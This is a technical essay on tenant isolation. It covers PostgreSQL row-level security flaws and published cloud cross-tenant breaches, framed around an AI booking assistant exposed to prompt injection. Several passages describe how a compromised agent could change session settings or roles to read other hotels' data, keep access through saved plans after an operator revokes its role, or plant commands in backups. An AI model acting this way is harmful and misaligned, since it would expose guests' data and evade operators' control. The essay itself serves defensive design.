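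A policy can also check new and changed rows. If the Alder's session tries to store a booking for the Birch, the check fails and PostgreSQL returns an error.

One table can have several policies of two types. A row has to satisfy at least one permissive policy and every restrictive policy. With permissive policies P₁ to Pₘ and restrictive policies R₁ to Rₙ, the rule is

**visible(row) = (P₁ or … or Pₘ) and R₁ and … and Rₙ**

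A developer might write a permissive policy that lets all hotel staff read bookings and a restrictive one that limits them to their own hotel's bookings. If the restrictive policy disappeared, the permissive one would let every staff member read all six rows.

The policy's protection depends on the identity it reads. Any session can change a setting like `app.hotel` without special permission. This is harmless while the application writes all the SQL, because a guest's note then can't change the setting. But an agent that writes its own SQL could change the setting to the Birch, and the policy would then allow access to the Birch's rows. The developer can prevent this by giving each hotel its own database login and having the policy read the login. A shared login that switches between a role for the Alder and a role for the Birch is not enough, because an agent that writes SQL can switch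 roles too.

Another risk is that services usually keep a pool of open connections and reuse them for different users. If the application sets the hotel for the whole session, the Birch's setting can still be in force when a request from the Alder uses the same connection. PostgreSQL lets the application set the hotel for a single transaction instead, after which the old value returns.

### Exempt roles and missing policies

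Policies never apply to superusers, the accounts with full control of the server, or to roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute. A table's owner is also exempt unless the developer forces the policies on the owner. This exemption is easy to overlook because the application often uses the same account that created the tables. Some applications have run under an exempt role or left policies off.

Views can pass an exemption on to other users. A view is a stored query that people read as if it were a table, and by default PostgreSQL applies the policies of the view's owner, not the reader's. If an exempt role owns a view of the bookings, a receptionist at the Alder who has permission to read the view sees all six bookings. Since version 15, developers can make a view use the reader's identity instead.

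If row-level security is on and a table has no policy, PostgreSQL returns no rows to anyone who is not exempt. If it is off, PostgreSQL ignores any policies on the table, and everyone with permission to read the table can read all of it. New tables start with it off, so the developer has to remember to turn it on for each one, which is still far better than having to remember something for each combination of tool and table.

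PostgreSQL deliberately exempts some of its own checks from row-level security policies. Suppose booking numbers must be unique across all hotels. If a clerk at the Alder tries to add a booking numbered 2 and PostgreSQL refuses because the number is in use, the clerk learns that a hidden booking exists. This is a small covert channel of the type Lampson described, and a developer can close it by requiring numbers to be unique only within each hotel.

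### Filtering or refusing

Filtering rows without notice can produce misleading answers. If the Alder's session queries the average nightly rate, PostgreSQL averages the two rows visible to that session and returns £107.50. The average of all six is about £184.17. An assistant with the first figure might tell a manager that it is the average for the whole service, because the result doesn't indicate that rows are missing.

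Shariq Rizvi and colleagues discussed this problem in *Extending Query Rewriting Techniques for Fine-Grained Access Control* (2004). They called silent filtering the Truman model, after *The Truman Show*, in which a man does not know that his world is a stage set. In their alternative, the database runs a query unchanged only if the user could work out the same answer from data they may see, and otherwise refuses it. It would answer a request for the Alder's average but refuse a request for the average of all bookings.

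Under the alternative, the Alder's staff would have to name the Alder in every query, since a plain request for tonight's arrivals covers all three hotels. The database would also have to decide whether each query can be answered from permitted data. This is hard for complex SQL, and the rules that Rizvi and colleagues proposed can reject harmless queries.

PostgreSQL filters reads and rejects forbidden writes. It also has a setting that makes it reject any query to which a policy would apply. Its backup program uses this setting by default because a backup that silently left out four of the six bookings would be worse than no backup. An agent's developer could use the setting for reports that must cover every hotel, so that the report fails if the login is subject to a policy.

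The choice of model makes little difference to what an attacker can read, but it affects what the operator notices. If an injected instruction makes the assistant look up the Birch's guests, a filter returns an empty result that looks like an ordinary search with no matches, while a refusal produces an error that someone can log and investigate.

### Why the filter must come first

The rewritten query has two conditions, one on the hotel and one on the rate. In ordinary queries, the planner may test conditions in whatever order is fastest, but with row-level security the order can affect what leaks.

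Suppose the query's own condition calls a function that logs every value it receives. If the database runs that function before the policy, the function receives all six rates. The policy then removes four rows and the result looks correct, but the log contains the rates of the Birch and the Cedar. A function that fails with an error message quoting its input can leak in the same way. Govind Kabra, Ravishankar Ramamurthy and S. Sudarshan analysed such leaks in *Redundancy and Information Leakage in Fine-Grained Access Control* (2006) and proposed that the planner choose only plans that run untrusted functions after the access check.

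PostgreSQL follows a similar rule. It tests the policy before the query's own conditions, but it may test a condition first if every function in it is marked leakproof, meaning the function reveals nothing about its input beyond its result. Only a superuser can mark a function leakproof. Comparing two whole numbers is leakproof, so the planner may safely test `rate > 100` before the policy. Most user-written functions are not leakproof, and running them after the policy check can slow a query.

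The rule depends on PostgreSQL recognising leaky conditions correctly, and in November 2026 its developers fixed a case where it did not. According to release notes copied by Releasebot, a site that collects software announcements, in *Postgresql Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the planner could treat a leaky function as safe when the function's input came from another part of the query. The planner now rejects such cases. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-116327 in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue.

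### Saved plans with the wrong policy

Planning takes time, so PostgreSQL can save a plan and reuse it. This has caused trouble when different users run the same plan. Suppose each hotel has its own role and policy, and the staff of all three hotels share a pool of connections. PostgreSQL runs a query for the Alder and saves a plan that contains the Alder's condition. The connection then switches to the Birch's role and runs the same query. If PostgreSQL reuses the Alder's plan instead of making a new one, the Birch's receptionist gets bookings 1 and 3, which belong to the Alder.

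Some flaws in PostgreSQL's row-level security could apply the wrong policy to a query, letting a user read or change forbidden rows. The developers fixed one, CVE-2016-2193, less than three months after they released the feature. Seven years later they fixed another, CVE-2023-2455, which arose when the planner merged a function's text into the query that called it. According to JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-41*, an advisory for users of the Julia programming language, the wrong policy can be applied when policies differ by role and the database plans a query under one role, then runs it under others.

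In *CVE-2024-10976* (2024), PostgreSQL acknowledged that the two fixes had missed tables inside subqueries, some functions, and views that use the reader's identity. The consequences were the same as before. On the same day, the developers fixed a related flaw in which a session could return to the wrong user after switching roles.

The fourth flaw in this family, CVE-2026-14666, had a different cause. PostgreSQL by then checked which role was running a saved plan, but not whether that role's rights had changed since the plan was made. Suppose a manager moves from the Birch to the Alder and an administrator removes the manager's account from the Birch's group. According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14666* (2026), an open session could keep using the old policy until some other event cleared the plan or the connection closed. The repair, described in Misch's *Invalidate plan cache after role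 changes*, makes PostgreSQL discard the affected plans whenever someone changes a role's memberships or attributes, or the ownership of the database. The developers released it on 13 August 2026, and PostgreSQL's *Release 18.6* (2026) credits two outside users with reporting the problem.

This flaw could have weakened the response to a compromised agent. An operator who notices an assistant behaving strangely may remove its role from a group to cut off its access. Before August, the assistant might still have been able to read the old rows through plans it had already saved, unless the operator also closed its connections.

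All four flaws arise only when policies depend on roles. They do not affect the policy on the six bookings, which reads the hotel from a setting, because PostgreSQL looks up the setting each time it runs the plan. The developer of an agent that writes SQL must therefore choose between settings, which the agent can change, and roles, which are harder to misuse but have needed four rounds of fixes. Using a separate login for each hotel, with no switching, avoids most of the problem, because saved plans belong to one connection and each connection then serves one hotel. Problems can still arise from functions that run under their owner's identity and from changes to a role's rights during a session.

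### Hidden values in the planner's statistics

To choose a good plan, PostgreSQL estimates how many rows each condition will match. It samples each column from time to time and stores the most common values, along with a histogram that divides the remaining values into equal groups. By default it keeps up to 100 common values and 101 histogram boundaries per column. For the six bookings, the histogram of rates would be all six rates in order.

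These statistics cover the whole table, including rows that a policy hides. When the planner estimates how many rows will match a condition, it may apply the condition's operator to values in the statistics. A user who can supply a leaky operator can therefore see some hidden values during planning, before PostgreSQL has tested any row against the policy. The rule that policies come before leaky functions does not prevent this, because it applies only to the finished plan.

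PostgreSQL's developers fixed one such leak in 2017 (CVE-2017-7484) that bypassed ordinary read permissions on tables, and another in 2019 (CVE-2019-10130) that bypassed row policies. Yet PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) reports that these fixes were incomplete. A user could still read sampled data that should have been hidden by a view, or by a row policy on a table with partitions or child tables.

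Partitions are common in services with many tenants. A developer may split the bookings table into one partition for each hotel, to make it easier to manage or to keep the hotels' rows apart on disk. The 2025 flaw affected tables split this way, even though the split looks like a step towards structural separation.

At the default settings, the leak could give an attacker only about 200 values from a column of 100,000, without showing which row each value came from. That would hardly matter for room types, but it would be a serious breach for passport numbers. The attacker also needs a way to supply the leaky operator, so the flaw is much harder to exploit through an agent whose login cannot create operators or functions.

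### Commands that skipped a policy

Each command that reads or changes rows has to apply the policies in the right places, so adding a command can introduce mistakes. PostgreSQL 15 introduced MERGE, which compares incoming data with a table and inserts, updates or deletes rows accordingly. In its first version, MERGE failed to test new rows against the policies for reading and updating. Users could therefore store rows that those policies should have forbidden, but they could not use the flaw to read hidden rows. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2023-39418, in 2023.

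The upsert, another command that combines two actions, has caused trouble for longer. It inserts a row or, if a row with the same key already exists, updates that row. According to *CVE-2017-15099* in the US National Vulnerability Database, upserts could disclose rows in spite of row policies to a user who could insert and update but lacked full permission to read. Nine years later the developers fixed CVE-2026-120154 in the same command. According to the notes that Releasebot copied, PostgreSQL tested the query's own conditions on the existing row before it tested the policy, so leaky conditions could reveal forbidden rows. Kabra and colleagues had described this type of leak twenty years earlier.

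The rules for upserts are also hard to state. In *BUG #19359*, a report on version 18.1, Krippner quoted the documentation as saying that certain insert checks apply only to rows that the command adds. In her test, an upsert that only needed to update an existing row failed until she added an insert policy. An overly strict check does not leak data, but it can tempt a developer to write a looser policy to get the application working.

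A developer can give the Alder's login a view that contains only the Alder's bookings instead of using row-level security, but such views have had a similar flaw. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 18.7 describe how an upsert through a view could change rows that the view should have hidden, and how a related form could show them. Baig and colleagues built one version of their system around filtered views. A design of that type was vulnerable to this flaw only if the login could write through the views.

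The most direct failure in 2026 affected the policies themselves. PostgreSQL has a command that removes everything belonging to a role, which administrators run before deleting the role. In CVE-2026-116311, an unprivileged role could use this command to remove itself from restrictive policies on tables it did not own. If one of those policies confined staff to their own hotel's rows, they would have had access to other hotels' rows from then on. PostgreSQL now leaves the policies unchanged and issues a warning.

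### What the severity scores assume

PostgreSQL's developers assign their own CVE numbers and score each flaw from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The flaws below are those scored in PostgreSQL's *Security Information*, the individual advisories or the November announcement from PostgreSQL (2026).

| Flaw | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-2455 | Saved plan with another role's policy | 4.2 |
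| CVE-2023-39418 | MERGE stored rows without checking some policies | 3.1 |
| CVE-2024-10976 | Saved plan with another role's policy | 4.2 |
| CVE-2025-8713 | Statistics revealed hidden values | 3.1 |
| CVE-2026-14666 | Saved plan with an out-of-date policy | 4.2 |
| CVE-2026-116311 | A role could remove itself from restrictive policies | 5.4 |

Five of the six scores lie between 3.1 and 4.2, the low end of the scale. The formula shows why. For a flaw whose effects stay within the database, it is

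**Score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × X × P × U**

with the result rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other letters stand for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw: V for the route of attack, X for its complexity, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether another person has to do something.

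For CVE-2024-10976, PostgreSQL rated the damage to confidentiality and integrity as low, so the first part is 2.51. It rated the complexity as high because an attacker has to tailor the attack to how a particular application reuses plans, switches users and writes its policies. That makes X 0.44 and the second part 1.62. The total is 4.13, which rounds up to 4.2.

JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-47* describes the same flaw but rates its attack complexity as low, which raises X to 0.77 and the score to 5.4. The higher score may be more accurate for an agent that writes its own SQL, because the agent can try thousands of queries and compare the results, while a person would need time and skill to work out how an application behaves.

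However, if the booking service never runs a saved plan under a second role, the agent cannot exploit CVE-2024-10976, no matter how many queries it tries. The vulnerability has the same score for a service that runs saved plans this way all day, where a persistent agent might find the pattern fairly quickly.

The scores are also based on an attacker with a database login, but a guest can inject a prompt without one. Changing the privileges required to none raises the 5.4 to 6.5. If a leak of another hotel's guest list also counts as high damage to confidentiality, the score becomes 8.2. PostgreSQL's 4.2 is still a reasonable rating of the database on its own, since CVSS base scores do not account for the service around it. But a company that puts off fixing every vulnerability scored below 7 could leave its main barrier between tenants unrepaired for months.

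### Flaws that expose the whole server

Flaws in row-level security were a small share of the security flaws PostgreSQL's developers fixed in 2026. They fixed 28 flaws in August (PostgreSQL, 2026), 14 of which scored 8.8 (Releasebot, *Postgresql Release Notes*, 2026), and 52 in November. In *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14*, Pogorelec (2026) counted 32 November flaws with the same score and reported that most of the code-execution bugs were memory errors or cases in which PostgreSQL treated a value as the wrong data type.

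*CVE-2026-16239* (2026) describes a flaw in PostgreSQL that let a user with an ordinary login make the database treat one type of data as another. The user could then run code of their choosing as the operating-system account that runs the database. That account can read and write all of PostgreSQL's data files, so an attacker with that access can bypass row policies, table permissions and the boundaries between databases by reading the files without going through PostgreSQL, which enforces those restrictions.

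If the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar each have their own database on one server, none of the flaws in row policies lets the Alder's login read the Birch's bookings. But CVE-2026-16239 would have exposed all three databases, just as it would have exposed a shared table. Containing such an attack requires each hotel to have its own server process under its own operating-system account. An attacker who took over the Alder's process would then need a second flaw, in the operating system, to reach the Birch's files. If the processes shared an account, the attacker could reach those files without a second flaw.

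Most of these flaws require unusual SQL, which an agent cannot send if its tools only let it fill in a date and a booking status. An agent that writes its own SQL has a far better chance of exploiting them. A fixed set of tools does not rule out every attack, however. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14669* (2026), another flaw with a score of 8.8, could be exploited by whoever chose the time zone for certain date conversions, and some applications let users choose their own time zone.

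Several of the flaws with a score of 8.8 affect the programs that administrators use for backups and maintenance, rather than the server directly. In one, the backup program pg_dump did not handle certain names safely, so someone who could create objects in a database could plant commands in the database's backup. Pogorelec advises administrators to update these programs along with the server if other people can create and name objects in their databases.

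For the booking company, such a flaw could defeat the separation even between three separate servers. The company probably makes all the backups with one set of tools and one set of credentials. If a compromised agent at the Alder can create tables, it could plant commands that run later under the administrator's account. That account also has access to the Birch and the Cedar, so the agent could reach them without ever holding the master credential.

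### Unknown use and undiscovered flaws

The advisories on row-level security flaws list the affected versions, the conditions for exploitation and the severity score, but not the number of attacks. Attacks would be hard to spot because the queries come from a valid login and succeed without an error. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has exploited the flaws.

The record also leaves out mistakes by the people who run databases. For example, an application that connects as a superuser bypasses every policy, even with every fix installed, but PostgreSQL does not count anything a superuser does as a vulnerability.

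It is also unknown how many flaws remain in PostgreSQL. *Security Information* lists seven per year from 2023 to 2025 in versions 14 to 18, but 96 in 2026, with 16 by May, 28 in August and 52 in November. Of those 96, 53 had a severity score of 8.8. The code did not become many times worse in one year, and some of the flaws were many years old. *12-Year-Old PostgreSQL Vulnerability Enables Database, Server Takeover* (Arghire, 2026) describes a flaw, fixed in August, that turned limited access for copying data into full control of the server. *PostgreSQL corrige 52 failles, dont une vieille de 22 ans* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that one of the November flaws was 22 years old.

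Much of the increase seems to come from better methods of searching for flaws. The August notes credit several discoveries to researchers who worked with Anthropic's model Claude or at OpenAI's Codex Security, and the November notes name Claude or an Anthropic programme for open-source software many times. That programme also reported two of the flaws in row policies, CVE-2026-116311 and CVE-2026-120154.

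Such searches leave fewer flaws in the code, but attackers can use similar tools. Releasebot's copy of the notes credits seven people or groups with reporting CVE-2026-120154, so evidently many who looked could find the flaw. Attackers can also use a published fix to work out where to look in servers that do not have it yet. Servers still on version 14 are in the worst position, because the November release was the last for that version and any flaws researchers find next will not be fixed in it.

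## Cross-tenant breaches in cloud platforms

A booking company that wants a separate database server for each hotel will probably rent the servers from a cloud provider, which then has to keep its own customers apart. Since 2021, security researchers have repeatedly found ways to cross the boundaries between customers, including in services that gave each customer a separate database or even a separate machine.

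The researchers worked from their own cloud accounts, and none of the providers has reported that anyone else exploited the flaws. The cases therefore show what an attacker could have taken.

### CosmosEscape

Cosmos DB is a database service on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft also stores data there for its own products, including Teams, Copilot and Entra ID, which manages logins. On 30 July 2026 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw that could have given an attacker full access to every database in the service. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains how the company's researchers found the flaw.

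Each Cosmos DB account had its own primary key, a secret that gave full read and write access to the account's databases. Customers sent queries to a gateway, which ran them. The gateway was on machines that many customers shared, but the databases were elsewhere. Customers could also isolate an account by restricting which network addresses could connect to it.

Cosmos DB accepts several query languages. It translated queries in one of them, Gremlin, into program code and ran that code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to allow only database operations. The researchers first used a gap in the sandbox's restrictions to run their own code on the gateway.

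No customer databases were on those machines. But to answer queries, the gateway obtained the account's primary key and connected to the database as any client would. It obtained primary keys with a signing key, which the researchers could also get. Anyone with the signing key could retrieve the primary key of any account, in any region and for any of the query languages, through addresses open to the internet. Wiz named the signing key the Cosmos Master Key.

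The same key opened a directory of all the accounts in a region, with their owners and network settings, because Microsoft kept the directory in Cosmos DB too. An attacker could have looked up a particular organisation, found its databases and then retrieved their keys.

An attacker on the gateway could have retrieved the primary keys for the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar without accessing the booking company's software, even if the company had separated them well by its own standards, with a Cosmos DB account and key for each and no shared login. Isolating the accounts from the network would not have helped, because the gateway enforced that isolation. Wiz also thought an attacker might have been able to change the isolation settings, since the master key gave write access to the directory.

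Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025. Two days later, Microsoft deployed a hot fix that blocked the Gremlin entry point, but it did not finish eliminating the master key until July 2026. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* reports one practitioner's explanation that this took so long because the gateway needed the key to fetch each account's credentials, and Microsoft had to rebuild how the service handled them. Microsoft searched for similar entry points and found none, but any that existed would have led to the same key wherever the new design was not yet in place.

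Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests, according to its statement in SecurityWeek's *Critical Flaw Allowed to Azure Cosmos DB Pwnage*. InfoQ points out that neither company has disclosed when the flaw entered the service or what period the log review covered. If the flaw was three years old and the logs went back one year, the review would have missed any attacks in the first two years. Microsoft also issued neither its own advisory nor a CVE number.

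### ChaosDB

Wiz had broken into the same service in August 2021. At the time, Cosmos DB included Jupyter notebooks, web pages where customers write and run code to analyse their data. Each customer's notebook ran in its own container, a walled-off environment for running software, inside a virtual machine.

Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes how researchers took full control of their own container and switched off its firewall, which Microsoft had set up inside the container. They could then reach Azure's internal management systems, where they obtained 25 certificates with their private keys. One certificate let them log in to the system that managed a whole regional cluster. Another could decrypt the encrypted primary keys of all the customers in that cluster.

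The cluster's management system listed more than 500 Cosmos DB instances. The login certificate also worked over the internet for clusters in other regions. Microsoft later confirmed to Wiz that the flaw had affected several thousand customers. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, any Azure user could have gained full control of another customer's databases.

Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August and saw that Microsoft had disabled the notebooks by 14 August. This did not cancel any keys that an attacker might already have copied, and Microsoft could not change customers' primary keys for them. BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'* reports that Microsoft asked about 3,300 customers to change their keys. Wiz thought all customers should, partly because Microsoft had been turning notebooks on by default in new accounts since February, so even customers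 who had never opened one could have had their keys copied.

Microsoft's investigation indicated that neither outsiders nor researchers had accessed customer data through the flaw, but Wiz wrote that it had gained access to customers' accounts. Both statements can be true if the researchers obtained keys but did not use them to read the data.

### ExtraReplica

After ChaosDB, the researchers wondered whether other Azure services had the same weakness. They chose to examine Azure Database for PostgreSQL Flexible Server, which gives each customer a dedicated virtual machine with its own PostgreSQL server. This is close to the strongest arrangement the booking company could choose for its hotels.

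Wiz's researchers had to exploit several flaws to get from one customer's server to another's. A bug in Microsoft's modifications to PostgreSQL, not in PostgreSQL itself, let them run code on their own cloud server. From there they could connect to other customers' servers in the same region, even one whose firewall settings refused all connections. Only the servers' login checks remained. Each server had an account for replication (copying an entire database to another machine) and recognised it by the name on a certificate, but the check was loose enough to accept a certificate it should have rejected. The researchers tested this by copying a database they had set up under a separate account.

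An attacker could have read the database of any customer who used public networking, which was the default. Microsoft's *Azure Database for PostgreSQL Flexible Server Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution* (2022) confirms that customers on private networks were safe. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers were vulnerable.

Wiz reported the flaws on 11 January 2022. By 13 January Microsoft had corrected the certificate check and isolated customers' virtual machines from each other, and it finished updating the existing servers on 25 February. Microsoft found in its analysis that nobody had used the flaws to access customer data.

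Google's Cloud SQL had a similar bug with a much less serious outcome. *The cloud has an isolation problem* describes how Wiz researchers took over their own database's container and then the virtual machine under it. They rated the impact as relatively small because Google strictly enforced the isolation between tenants. Google's security team also noticed the researchers and contacted them, which was the first time anyone had caught them in a year of similar research on most of the major cloud providers.

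### GatewayToHeaven and a later flaw in Apigee

Google's Apigee checks requests from the users of a company's software and passes them to the company's own systems. Google runs it in a separate project, with separate resources, for each customer. Amiad's *GatewayToHeaven* describes a way out of such a project that the security company Focal Security reported to Google.

Every project had its own pipeline for processing usage data. The pipeline ran under a service account that could also read and write shared storage, where Google kept the access logs and analytics of all Apigee customers. Focal Security first gained control of a weaker account in its own project. That account could not access the shared storage, but it could alter software that the pipeline loaded, which let Focal Security take over the pipeline's account.

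The logs could contain access tokens, which an attacker could have used to impersonate the users of another company's service. At a bank, the attacker might have moved a user's money. The attacker could also have altered the logs to hide the intrusion. Amiad notes in *Preemptively Mitigating Cross-Tenant Vulnerabilities* that Apigee logged web addresses and their parameters but not the bodies or headers of requests, so companies that kept secrets out of addresses were much less exposed.

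Google fixed the flaw in a new version of Apigee. NVD's *CVE-2025-13292 Detail* (2025) gives Google's severity score of 7.6 out of 10 and links to release notes from 16 October 2025. Google told Focal Security that nobody had abused the flaw. Apigee Hybrid, which customers host themselves, does not use the shared storage and was not vulnerable.

A second route between Apigee customers turned up in 2026. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes two of Google's own service accounts, which ran analytics queries on data in customers' projects and had broad read access to Apigee customers' storage. These accounts could fail in the same way as Hardy's compiler. A customer could change what one of them found in the customer's project, so that it read another customer's files and returned their contents.

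Tenable reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and NVD's *CVE-2026-12879 Detail* dates the patch to 12 June. Google added strict validation to the system that runs the queries. Hardy would have doubted this type of repair, because validation does not reduce what the service accounts can read. Unless Google also narrowed the accounts' permissions, an attacker who found another way to misdirect the accounts could expose the same files.

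### The Entra ID actor-token flaw

Entra ID stores an organisation's user accounts and controls who can log in to its Microsoft services. Each organisation is a tenant. Programs access tenants' data through shared interfaces, using a token that identifies the tenant it came from. The interfaces rely on filter-based access control, which means they must check that the token came from the tenant whose data the program is requesting.

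In July 2025 the researcher dirkjanm found that Microsoft's older Azure AD Graph interface accepted actor tokens without properly checking which tenant had issued them, a flaw that Practical 365's *Death by Token* describes. *One Token to rule them all*, by dirkjanm, explains that Microsoft's services use these undocumented tokens to act for a user when they communicate with each other. Such a token could impersonate anyone in a tenant for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. With a token from a test tenant, dirkjanm could act as any user in other tenants, including their most powerful administrators.

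An attacker could have read an organisation's user details, settings and device recovery keys. By impersonating an administrator, the attacker could also have created accounts and reached the organisation's email, files and Azure resources. Stricter login rules would not have protected organisations, because actor tokens bypassed such rules.

dirkjanm reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. On 6 August it also stopped customers' credentials from obtaining actor tokens for that interface, and on 4 September it issued CVE-2025-55241. Microsoft's internal telemetry showed no abuse. Customers had little means of checking this for themselves, because the interface kept no log of what anyone read. Changes to a tenant usually left a record, but it would have looked as though one of the organisation's own administrators had made them.

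### Separate storage and shared authority

The table sorts the failures into three types. A sandbox includes any limit on what customers can do inside their own part of the service.

| Case | Sandbox | Master credential | Tenant check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosEscape | Customers could run code on the gateway | Signing key that retrieved any account's primary key | No failure needed |
| ChaosDB | Customers could take over the notebook's container and remove its firewall | Certificates that opened a cluster and decrypted its customers' keys | No failure needed |
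| ExtraReplica | Customers could run code on their own database machine | None | Servers accepted a certificate with the wrong name |
| GatewayToHeaven | A weak account could change the pipeline's software | Pipeline account with access to all customers' logs | No failure needed |
| Apigee, 2026 | Customers could alter the data that Google's accounts queried | Analytics accounts that could read many customers' storage | Google did not check whose files a query would read |
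| Entra ID | None | None by design, but the missing check made any actor token work as one | The interface did not compare the token's tenant with the target |

Customers with their own databases and machines were still vulnerable because, in each case, a component with legitimate access to their data would have released it. The gateway used valid primary keys, and the PostgreSQL servers would have sent copies through an account that existed for making copies. None of the researchers broke through a hypervisor or read another customer's disk directly.

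The alternative explanation is that the providers separated customers' data but let some components read more than one customer's data. Almost any breach can be explained this way in hindsight, because some component always turns out to have had too much authority. A fairer test is to ask what an attacker could still have done if every component had held credentials for only one customer.

GatewayToHeaven would have exposed no other customers, because the pipeline's account could have read only its own customer's logs. ChaosDB would have exposed only the attacker's own database. CosmosEscape might still have exposed other customers, because many of them shared a gateway. An attacker who controlled it might have collected their keys one at a time as it answered their queries. To prevent this, Microsoft would have needed a separate gateway for each customer as well as separate keys. Still,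 exposing the customers on one group of machines is much less serious than exposing every customer in every region.

ExtraReplica doesn't fit this explanation. Microsoft had given each server its own identifier, and the certificate was supposed to contain it, so no single certificate should have worked for every server. A badly written check defeated that separation. Entra ID's tokens also named their tenant, but the interface did not check that it matched the tenant being accessed. Both failures resemble a missing condition in a database query more than a misplaced master key.

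Shared authority is therefore the better explanation for both Cosmos DB cases and both Apigee cases, while faulty checks explain the other two. In GatewayToHeaven the storage was shared as well. Google gave each customer a separate project but gathered everybody's logs in one place. The booking company could easily do the same if it set up separate databases for three hotels but sent all their queries, including guests' names, to one log.

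Some customers escaped these flaws because they had barriers that did not depend on the component that failed. Private networking protected customers from ExtraReplica, and Apigee Hybrid protected companies from GatewayToHeaven. dirkjanm thought a token from the public cloud was unlikely to work in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, since those have their own signing keys, but could not test this without access to one. Network isolation did not protect Cosmos DB accounts, because it depended on the gateway, which the attacker would have controlled.

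Customers have few other defences against a flaw in the provider's systems. Amiad recommends keeping secrets out of logged fields, switching off features that collect unneeded data and copying logs to a separate store. Self-hosting the software removes the risk posed by the provider's shared systems, but Amiad advises smaller organisations against it because they would have to secure the infrastructure themselves.

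### PEACH and the boundary around customers' code

Wiz used lessons from its early cases to develop PEACH, a method for reviewing how well a service isolates its tenants. The reviewer first asks how complex each customer-facing interface is, whether customers share it and what kind of boundary surrounds it. The reviewer then judges the strength of the boundary by five factors, whose initials spell PEACH. The table gives Wiz's definitions of these factors and the gaps that *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* found in ChaosDB.

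| Factor | Requirement | Gap in ChaosDB |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Tenants and their machines have minimal permissions | A customer's virtual machine could use a shared administrator certificate |
| Encryption | Each tenant's data has its own key | One shared key protected all tenants' database keys |
| Authentication | Each tenant uses its own validated key to communicate with the management systems | A server accepted a self-signed certificate without validating it |
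| Connectivity | Machines cannot connect to each other unless the tenants involved approve | The firewall was inside the container, which could also reach the management system |
| Hygiene | No unneeded secrets, software or logs are left where an attacker could find them | The customer's environment gave access to unrelated certificates and keys |

The boundary in ChaosDB was a container inside a virtual machine. Wiz considers this sufficient for a fairly simple interface but not for a notebook that runs any code the customer writes. A service can therefore improve its isolation by simplifying the interface, strengthening the boundary, or giving each customer or region its own copy of a shared component.

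The third improvement would have limited the damage from both Cosmos DB flaws, even without separate keys for every customer. If Microsoft had used a different signing key in each region, an attacker with one key could have opened only the accounts in that region.

Wiz designed PEACH with ChaosDB in mind, so its good fit with that case is not evidence that the method works. CosmosEscape is a slightly better test because Wiz found it later. A reviewer who asked whether each tenant had its own key for reaching the management systems would have had reason to object to a signing key that worked for all tenants. But this is only one case, and the reviewer would have had to know that the key existed. Wiz complains that providers publish little about how they isolate their customers.

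After CosmosEscape, Wiz advised more specifically that a multi-tenant service needs at least one strong boundary around any place where a tenant's code or queries run. The boundary should have a small attack surface that the provider audits heavily. The provider should treat everything inside as untrusted, and keeping less inside makes it easier to keep powerful credentials out.

How well isolation contains an attacker depends on where the boundary is. The Cosmos DB gateway ran customers' queries and could also obtain the signing key, so even a perfect boundary around the whole gateway would have left the attacker and the key on the same side. If the boundary had surrounded only the query engine, the engine would have had to request data from an outside program, which could have rejected requests for other accounts' data.

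The outside program would then make the tenant check, so the design still depends on a filter, but the program can be short and does not have to run customers' code. The check in ExtraReplica was short and still wrong, so Microsoft's repair both corrected it and closed the network between customers' machines.

### How the researchers chose their targets

These cases are not enough to tell how often cloud isolation fails, because researchers usually publish only when they get through. The number of services they tried is unknown, and the same flaws would be alarming if they had tried ten but fairly reassuring if they had tried a thousand. Cloud SQL is a rare published example of a boundary that held, and Wiz reported it because the researchers had found another flaw before reaching that boundary.

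The choice of targets also affects the comparison between structural separation and filters. Before finding ExtraReplica, Wiz was looking for a service that gave each customer a dedicated virtual machine inside the provider's internal environment, might let customers run code, and held valuable data. A service with shared tables and row-level security would not have met the first criterion, so a sample chosen this way is not evidence that separate machines fail more often than filters.

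Counting CVE entries would not solve the problem, because even minor flaws in PostgreSQL's row-level security have CVE numbers, while cloud providers have often fixed flaws in their own systems without one, as Microsoft did with ExtraReplica and CosmosEscape. The public record is therefore much more complete for PostgreSQL's filters than for the structures around them in the cloud.

Some of the discoverers also have a commercial reason to emphasize the worst that could have happened. Wiz sells cloud security products, and Amiad invites readers of the write-up to hire Focal Security for an assessment. Providers, for their part, have a reason to emphasize that no harm occurred. The accounts of ExtraReplica are the easiest to trust, because Microsoft published its own technical explanation, which agrees with Wiz's on the bug, the open network and the loose certificate check. The public accounts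 of CosmosEscape are Wiz's description and a statement from Microsoft that confirms a vulnerability and its repair but gives few technical details.

The assurances that nobody else used the flaws also vary in strength. Searching a provider's logs for activity that matches a known attack gives better evidence than an absence of complaints, but it works only if the logs recorded the activity and go back far enough. Some caution is warranted, because the researchers had spent a year breaking into the internal systems of several providers before one provider noticed.

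### Replacing the customer with an AI agent

The attackers in these cases were skilled people who used their own accounts rather than a manipulated AI agent. They could run code, inspect the results and try again for weeks. A guest who writes a note to the Alder's assistant has none of these advantages. With a fixed set of narrow tools, the assistant could not have sent the queries or tokens these attacks required.

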